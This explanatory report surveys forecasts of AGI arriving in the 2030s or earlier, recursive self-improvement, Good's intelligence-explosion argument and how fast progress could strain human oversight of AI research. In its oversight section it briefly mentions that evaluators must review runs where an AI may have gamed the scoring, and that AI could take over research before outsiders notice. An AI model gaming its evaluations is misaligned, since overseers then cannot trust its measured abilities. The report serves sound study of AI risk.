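# AGI in the 2030s, recursive self-improvement and the limits of human oversight

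## What is being claimed, and what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A much-discussed claim is that AGI will arrive in the 2030s and then quickly improve itself into superintelligence, faster than people can monitor or govern it.

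Each step in this chain can happen without the next. For example, AGI could arrive in 2034 and companies could put millions of copies of it to work on AI research, but progress might continue at roughly its old pace if good ideas had become very hard to find by then, or if the copies had too few chips to test their ideas on. In some runs of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of future AI progress, AI takes over all of AI research but the acceleration still dies out, at least until more computing power arrives.

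If self-improvement works, but each new generation of AI takes months to train and governments insist on testing it before it builds the next, superintelligence might arrive within a few years and people would still have time to examine every step. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can already take three months or more. They also say that AI may become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society longer to respond.

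Oversight can also fall behind without an intelligence explosion. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI has increased the company's volume of new code so much that human review has become a bottleneck.

### Artificial general intelligence

AGI has no agreed test. Definitions differ on which work counts and which people a machine has to outperform, and these differences can change a forecast by decades.

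One of the most demanding versions of AGI comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group of respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation on the same terms. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the forecasts were about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they suspect that the framing of the questions contributed a lot to it.

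The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) limits its definition of AGI to non-physical work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. No test exists that would settle whether an AI meets this definition. The institute instead asks the members of its forecasting panel when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists.

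The AI Futures Project pays special attention to a much narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI that can do all the coding for a project to build AGI and so could replace its programmers. Such a system might be very bad at running a school or arguing a case in court, and would then fall well short of the institute's definition. The milestone matters because programming is a large part of building AI, so an Automated Coder could speed up progress before AGI exists.

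Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set the human standard lower in *From AGI to ASI*. They define AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They treat intelligence as a continuum and see no need for a sharp threshold. They also expect the first system that meets their standard to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are far better at some things than at others. This unevenness is one reason people can disagree about whether a given system is AGI.

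### Superintelligence and takeoff

Definitions of superintelligence vary just as much. Genewein and colleagues have in mind a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beats the best human players at the board game Go, does not qualify because it plays only that game. The AI Futures Project compares AI with individuals instead. It defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a lower standard than outdoing an entire research field, so an AI could presumably meet it sooner. Genewein and colleagues point out that physics and the theory of computation constrain any system, however intelligent,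 so neither definition implies unlimited power.

Takeoff is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on its length. When human-level AI will arrive is a separate question. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, separates the two in its research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), using "timelines" for the period up to the automation of coding or research and "takeoff" for what comes after. Forecasts measure takeoff from different starting points, so the starting point needs checking in each one. The METR note measures it from an AI that surpasses human researchers. Some of the AI Futures Project's figures start at the Automated Coder, so they include the time it takes to automate the rest of research.

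An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues concentrate on the software-driven kind, which would come from better algorithms, data and code, with the stock of computer chips held fixed. They do so because a company can use improved software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually means waiting years for factories.

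### Recursive self-improvement

A recursive process takes its own output as its next input. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, explains the idea with a family tree in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* Someone asks a current AI to create a better one, its child, then asks the child to create a child of its own, and so on. Zittrain adds that one difficulty is that somebody, or some system, has to decide at every generation what counts as "better".

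Writers use the term recursive self-improvement in two senses, and mixing them causes a good deal of confusion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all of the work or the gains soon taper off. Anthropic uses it only for cases where an AI system autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Recursive self-improvement is already under way in Ord's sense. The kind Anthropic describes has not happened, and the company considers it possible but not inevitable.

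*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process that can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres. Neither sense requires a single program that rewrites its own code. The process is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity to make more. A company's growing use of AI in its research therefore does not by itself show that it has a self-sustaining loop.

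### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of a runaway process its classic form. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that later writers usually date to 1965, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
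3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The writer Vernor Vinge later quoted this condition in *Technological Singularity*.

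The argument is weakest between the third step and the fourth, because one better machine is not enough for an explosion. Ord observes that Good takes for granted that the process can repeat, with each machine designing the next. The gains must also stay large enough as it repeats. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument premise by premise and identifies this as its most crucial assumption. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

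Much depends on this thesis. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become even 22% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers mentions this kind of diminishing return as one way the thesis could fail. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Good's argument doesn't rule out any of these possibilities. Chalmers thought the thesis plausible enough to take seriously, and noted that it need only hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

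*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the same condition in terms of research: progress becomes self-reinforcing when a small gain in AI's research ability produces enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries. This point isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence, so it could come before AGI, or AGI could arrive without it. Economists and AI researchers express the balance between added research and growing difficulty as r, the returns to research effort, and progress speeds up when r is above 1.

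### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Most are large language models, which are networks of billions of numbers that are adjusted during training on text and other data.

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a different network design or a better mix of training data. Engineers turn an idea into code, and researchers test it, often by training small models with and without the change and estimating from the results whether it would help at full size. Promising ideas go into the main training run, in which large numbers of chips adjust the network over weeks or months. The model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. Later it attempts problems with checkable answers, for instance in mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Finally, staff test the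 model for ability, dangerous skills and misbehaviour, and decide who may use it.

The finished model can immediately start work on its successor, so the cycle can repeat. The generation time is the length of one full cycle.

Automation of AI research means the share of the research done by AI, and it can be high at one stage and low at another. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The AI Futures Project uses "research taste" to mean skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI without research taste could write all of a company's code, but people would still have to direct the research.

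Compute is the computing power that companies use to train AI, run it and test new ideas. These uses compete, since a chip running an AI researcher cannot also run that researcher's experiments. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Over the same period, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result each year to roughly a third of the previous year's level. Better software can therefore substitute for more chips, and a software-driven intelligence explosion would depend on this substitution.

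### Time horizons and capabilities indices

Forecasters need a way to track progress across years. A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a score, is useful until models get nearly everything right, when their scores become too similar to distinguish them. Two newer measures are meant to avoid this problem.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has more than one hundred tasks, largely in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks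 get longer. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the AI spends on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. The OpenAI model GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

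The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times are more like new hires than experienced staff who know the project. Results vary widely by field. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that range by May 2026.

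A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score so that models from different years can be compared. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. It uses a statistical method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is by comparing results where several models have taken the same benchmarks. A model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks.

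The index has no natural unit. Epoch AI converts it back into expected scores on particular tests. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the index to IQ and warns against treating equal steps as equal gains in ability. A straight line on a chart of the index is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, built mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

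### Human oversight

Human oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems do, understand it, and stop or correct it in time. The speed of AI progress affects all of these. Ord warns that self-improvement could push capabilities ahead of safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between successive models would also remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause.

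Oversight begins inside the company. Staff and automated monitors read records of what AI agents have done, reviewers check code before it is used, and managers decide which internal jobs to give to AI. This internal oversight matters most for self-improvement, because companies use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over a substantial part of AI research before anyone outside notices.

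Outside evaluators such as METR provide a second check when companies give them access. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a typical time-horizon measurement, partly because several people must review runs in which the AI may have gamed the scoring. That delay is tolerable when new models appear every few months, but if they appeared every few days, each model would be replaced before its results were ready.

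Laws can require companies to disclose what they are doing, admit auditors or stop, but they currently apply to AI research only in limited ways. Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. They want governments to prepare responses in advance, since an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

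## The case for AGI in the 2030s

Forecasts that AGI will arrive in the 2030s fall between those that expect it within about three years and those that expect it in the 2040s or later. The main argument for the 2030s is that AI is improving fastest at work whose results a computer can check, but will take some years to become reliable at long, loosely specified work. Growth in compute may also slow from around 2030, which would spread the remaining chance of AGI over the following decade.

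Careful forecasters spread their probability for AGI's arrival over many years. The median is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing, and the quartiles are the dates by which that chance reaches 25% and 75%.

### Metaculus and the named forecasters

One of the public forecasts closest to the 2030s view comes from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who takes part. By about mid-2026, some 1,900 people had answered its question about the first "general AI system". Their combined median was November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. Rough interpolation puts about 40% of the probability in the years 2030 to 2039 and about the same amount before 2030.

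The question requires a system to pass four tests, which Longterm Wiki lists as a Turing test (in which judges try to tell the system from a person), a robotics test, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and APPS (programming problems). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, objects that robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do most remote office work and still fail the robotics test. A system could also pass all four tests without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. The November 2030 date could therefore be too late or too early for AGI defined as AI that can do most intellectual work.

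Combining this question with two others on Metaculus gives the odd result that superintelligence arrives before the "general" system. The median for a "weakly general" system was September 2027. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes this as a system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy, including maths problems from a university entrance exam and a complex video game. A smaller group of 357 forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after the weakly general system, with quartiles of 8 and 117 months. Adding the two medians gives early 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the "general" system. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and the groups differ. Still, the order makes sense only if the forecasters expect robotics to be the last test that AI passes, or if they never compared their answers.

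The dates also move a lot. In February 2026 the median for general AI was 2033, which 80,000 Hours noted had risen by two years in the previous twelve months. By mid-year it had fallen by at least two years. The Metaculus median for the weakly general system had earlier been June 2028.

Individual forecasters have changed their minds in much the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks people who have published at least two precise forecasts with a range of uncertainty. They include Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. FutureSearch treats them all as forecasting when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, although it admits that this definition fits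 some of the forecasters only loosely.

Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Over the following year, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd moved theirs later, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch's forecaster was among them and suspected that the next change would go in the same direction, although a forecaster who can predict the next revision should already have made it.

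### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it does.

The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it happens, experts expect it in 2050 at the median, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

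These years assume that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which has an 80% chance. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median would fall between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it shows that the typical expert on the panel gives the 2030s a chance of 20% at most.

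The definition explains part of the gap with Metaculus's forecast. The institute excludes physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach, but it sets a high standard for everything else. The panel could also take years to agree that AGI has arrived.

Experts on the panel expect AI to matter even before AGI arrives. On average they gave a 35% chance that its impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, and another 35% chance that it will be larger, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans. The second figure is well above the roughly 20% chance they implicitly give AGI by 2039, so some of them seem to expect enormous changes from AI that falls short of the institute's definition of AGI.

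### Surveys of AI researchers

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a 25% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by the early 2030s, and a 50% chance by 2047. 80,000 Hours points out that the same researchers gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since a machine that can do every task can also do AI research.

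In a newer wave of the survey, the median date for machines that can do every task was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The median was 2061 in the 2016 wave, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Another shift as large as the last one would bring it into the 2030s. The research group AI Impacts ran the newer wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

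The answers were 21 months old when they appeared, and the survey probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues. Selection may also bias the results in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. It also warns that even experts have no track record of predicting AGI.

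Two smaller surveys give earlier dates. In the 2025 edition of an open forecasting survey, the median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, which AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls fairly aggressive. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031, but the sample is small.

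The table lists the main forecasts, with a few earlier and narrower ones for comparison. The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

| Forecast | Definition | Median | Quartiles | Date made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | Four tests, including robotics | November 2030 | March 2028 and October 2036 | About mid-2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Tasks easy for a college graduate | September 2027 | September 2026 and November 2029 | About mid-2026 |
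| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top-tenth professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 and 2065 | April to May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | – | April to May 2026 |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | Early 2030s (lower) | October 2023 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | – | December 2024 |
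| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Every occupation automatable | 2098 | – | December 2024 |
| Open forecasting survey, in AI Futures Project | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | – | 2025 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | Wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a trained person | 2029 to 2031 (middle answer) | – | October 2026 |
| Eli Lifland | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 | – | November 2026 |

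Lifland's forecast is the newest, and none of the others account for the evidence behind it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress almost twice as fast as it had historically, largely because of AI. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. No forecast in the table dates from after November 2026. The Metaculus crowd and the expert panel might well give earlier dates if asked again today.

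### Fast progress on checkable work, slower progress elsewhere

A computer can quickly check whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right number, so companies can train an AI on huge numbers of such problems. Feedback is much poorer for work such as running a department or planning a research programme. The result may take months to appear, other causes may have affected it, and experienced people may disagree on whether it was good.

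Longer tasks are harder because they give an AI more chances to make a mistake. If one uncorrected error ruins the work, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time and doesn't correct its mistakes has only a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need to get about 99.8% of the steps right, or notice and fix its own mistakes. This is why an AI can be excellent at short exercises and still need supervision on a long project.

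The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks hide this weakness because their tidy tasks exaggerate what AI can do in a real job. Naam cites data, published by November 2026, on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. In these data, AI succeeds on much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends suggest. Naam also finds that the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends predicted.

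The slower growth affects the date of AGI more than the shorter tasks do. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is a little over nine doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working year in the middle of 2029. If it doubles every seven months, it gets there in late 2031, and if it doubles once a year, it gets there in 2035.

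If AI's horizon on messy real work is only a tenth as long, it needs just over three more doublings to reach a year. At seven months each, these take about two years, which moves the date from 2031 to 2033. If the horizon on real work also doubles only every 14 months, the date moves into the 2040s. Naam's comparison of growth rates could therefore matter a great deal, though it covers only four months at one company. A year-long horizon is also only a rough proxy for AGI, which must cover far more than software.

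The expert panel seems to have expected much slower growth. Its median expert forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 but did not expect eight hours until 2030, which is little more than one doubling in three or four years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. Mythos Preview came close to the experts' figure for the end of 2026 before the survey closed, which is a reason to give the experts' later dates somewhat less weight.

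Hassabis has explained what he thinks current AI lacks. In an April 2026 interview, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* summarises, he listed several problems:

- Models do not keep learning from experience after training, as people do.
- They lose track of important information over long conversations and tasks.
- They can solve hard mathematical problems and still make elementary mistakes in reasoning.

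An employee needs these abilities on a project lasting months, but a short exam question hardly tests the first two. Hassabis considers solving these problems essential for AGI, and his dates used to fit the 2030s view well. In December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, so between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029, adding that he was "updating nearer and nearer". He moved his dates partly because of progress in AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so his dates may not be purely forecasts.

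Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and founding member of OpenAI, also thought in October 2025 that AGI was another decade away, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* But by December he had tried new coding agents and described programming as a profession in upheaval. Code is among the easiest kinds of work to check, so his experience is better evidence of rapid progress in coding than of an end to the lag in other kinds of work.

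In the Cybernews survey, just over half of researchers thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought that current methods are enough and 26% thought that they might be. If AGI does need a breakthrough, its date is hard to predict from trends, because researchers might find the missing idea next year or in fifteen years. That uncertainty is a reason to put substantial probability on the 2030s, even when current progress looks very fast.

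### Slower growth in compute

The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fourfold a year, a pace that would increase it roughly a millionfold in a decade. This growth has to slow at some point, unless AI makes the economy vastly larger first. Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion today and that chips will provide a hundred times more compute per dollar in ten years. Another decade of fourfold annual growth would then raise the cost of one run to about $10 trillion, around a third of what the US economy produces in a year.

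In its third report, published in 2026, the international panel that reviews the field every five years for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence concludes that the strategy of using ever more compute and data is already running into limits on both. It also finds that investment in AI infrastructure is unprecedented and is straining supplies of energy and fresh water (summarised in Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). The estimate of a slowdown around 2030 is a judgement about how long companies can keep finding enough money, electricity and chips, and it could easily be wrong by several years.

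Companies have other ways to make progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) looks back at a March 2025 forecast that four sources of improvement would last through 2028: pretraining on text, training by trial and error, giving a model more compute while it answers, and software that lets it work as an agent. All four were still working in October 2026. The AI100 panel also sees the field shifting towards models that use more compute when answering. Each of these methods needs chips, though, so a shortage would affect them all.

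Better algorithms would partly offset slower growth in compute. Recent algorithmic improvements have had the same effect as tripling compute each year. Actual compute has also grown fourfold a year, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. If growth in actual compute fell to 1.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving as before, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 60% as fast when measured in doublings. Progress would slow more if researchers had too few chips to test new algorithms, and less if AI became much better at finding them.

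Slower compute growth can make AGI less likely to arrive in the 2030s even if the median forecast stays in that decade. Suppose AGI has a 12% chance of arriving in each year from 2027, if it hasn't arrived already. It then has a 32% chance of arriving before 2030, 49% in the 2030s and 19% later, with a median in mid-2032. If slower compute growth cuts the yearly chance to 6% from 2030, the median moves to the start of 2035, but the chance of AGI in the 2030s falls to 31% and the chance of a later date rises to 37%.

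Slower growth in compute can therefore put a forecaster's median in the mid-2030s while lowering the overall probability that AGI arrives in that decade. To be confident that AGI will arrive in the 2030s, a forecaster must also believe that AI will be close enough to AGI by 2030 to get there at the slower pace.

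## The case for AGI before 2030

People who expect AGI before 2030 think AI will automate AI research before most other work. The automated researchers would then work on whatever AI still lacks, including the abilities on Hassabis's list, such as learning from experience and keeping track of a long project. If this happens in 2027 or 2028, AI's current weakness at long, loosely specified work is a poor guide to what it will be able to do in 2029, because far more researchers would be working on the problem, and working faster.

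The expected slowdown in compute growth also favours an early date for AGI, because a year before the slowdown should bring more progress than a year after it.

AI research is also unusually easy to automate. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the work as largely making complex software run faster, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces. Much of this is software engineering, and a computer can check many of the results, such as whether a training run got faster.

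### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has turned this argument into a computer model with 33 adjustable parameters. It simulates a leading AI company roughly as follows:

1. The inputs are the expected growth of the company's compute and of its research staff. The model combines training compute with the efficiency of the software into effective compute, its main measure of how capable the company's AI is.
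2. More capable AI can do a larger share of the coding. The model combines the work of AI agents and human programmers into a total amount of coding labour.
3. Coding labour and chips determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from them. Together they set the speed at which software improves.
4. Better software increases effective compute, which improves AI's coding and research taste, and the cycle starts again.

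AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its first milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, could automate all white-collar work. AGI only has to match skilled people, so it would arrive no later than Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

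The hardest part is estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original version relied on time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether each doubling will come faster than the last. According to METR's research note, the assumption about doubling times alone can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's simpler model, which has eight parameters, predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

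In its August 2026 update, the project therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making them twice as fast, and he expected an Automated Coder to correspond to a 20-fold speedup. He also expected the gain over working without AI (the speedup minus one) to double every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. If AI made programmers only 4% faster in August, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same growth rate would still lead to an Automated Coder in the first half of 2030. Starting from the twofold speedup but with a doubling time of ten months would delay it by nearly as much, so an early date depends heavily on growth staying fast.

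Kokotajlo also tried basing the forecast on time horizons and on company revenue, and all three methods gave nearly the same date. He took this as a reason for more confidence. But he chose the parameters for each method himself, and the project acknowledged that its members might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project's new model initially pushed its forecasts later. In April 2025, the project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. By December, it had moved its median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, which it attributed to better modelling of how AI automates research.

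The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier still. Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, lowering the model's estimate of 70% to account for factors it omits. The update also lowered the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs, because the model now included the time needed to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better software.

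The largest revision came on 10 November, days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Like the August forecasts, these assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down. They used several methods:

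| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speedups that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks keeps rising as it has so far | Late 2027 |
| Each point on Epoch's capabilities index keeps adding more speedup than the last | July or December 2027 |
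| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming a software-driven intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on recent data from Anthropic. An error in those data would affect several rows at once. However, the extrapolations of research taste, reported speedups and task automation are cautious in one respect, because they leave out any further acceleration from AI itself.

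The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speedup as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer had less than a 4% chance. They produced the new date by keeping only the runs that matched that speedup. These runs may match for the wrong reasons, and the team could not determine why the model had gone wrong. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speedup in May, the predicted dates became later.

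Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Company targets and insiders' odds

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Hyperdimensional, the company planned to have automated research "interns" as an earlier stage in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, while people remained central to the work. That is arguably about what one would expect from an intern, so the plan seems roughly on schedule.

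A target is weaker evidence than a forecast. It shows where a company is putting its money and staff, but an ambitious date also helps to attract both, and the company loses little by missing it. OpenAI cautions against reading its reports on research acceleration as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. An automated researcher that works under human direction could presumably meet the March 2028 target. Anthropic has forecast that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

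Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated the chance of the more demanding milestone, an AI that trains a more powerful successor with no human involved, at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). He argues that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, such as scaling up systems, debugging them and adjusting parameters.

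One of Clark's examples is an Anthropic test in which a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Results were weaker on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can turn a partly trained model into a useful assistant. The best systems reached about half the human score. Clark also acknowledged that no AI had come up with an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

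Clark has since brought his estimate forward and now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He knows more than most forecasters about what unreleased models can do, but he has a financial interest in a company whose value depends on rapid progress.

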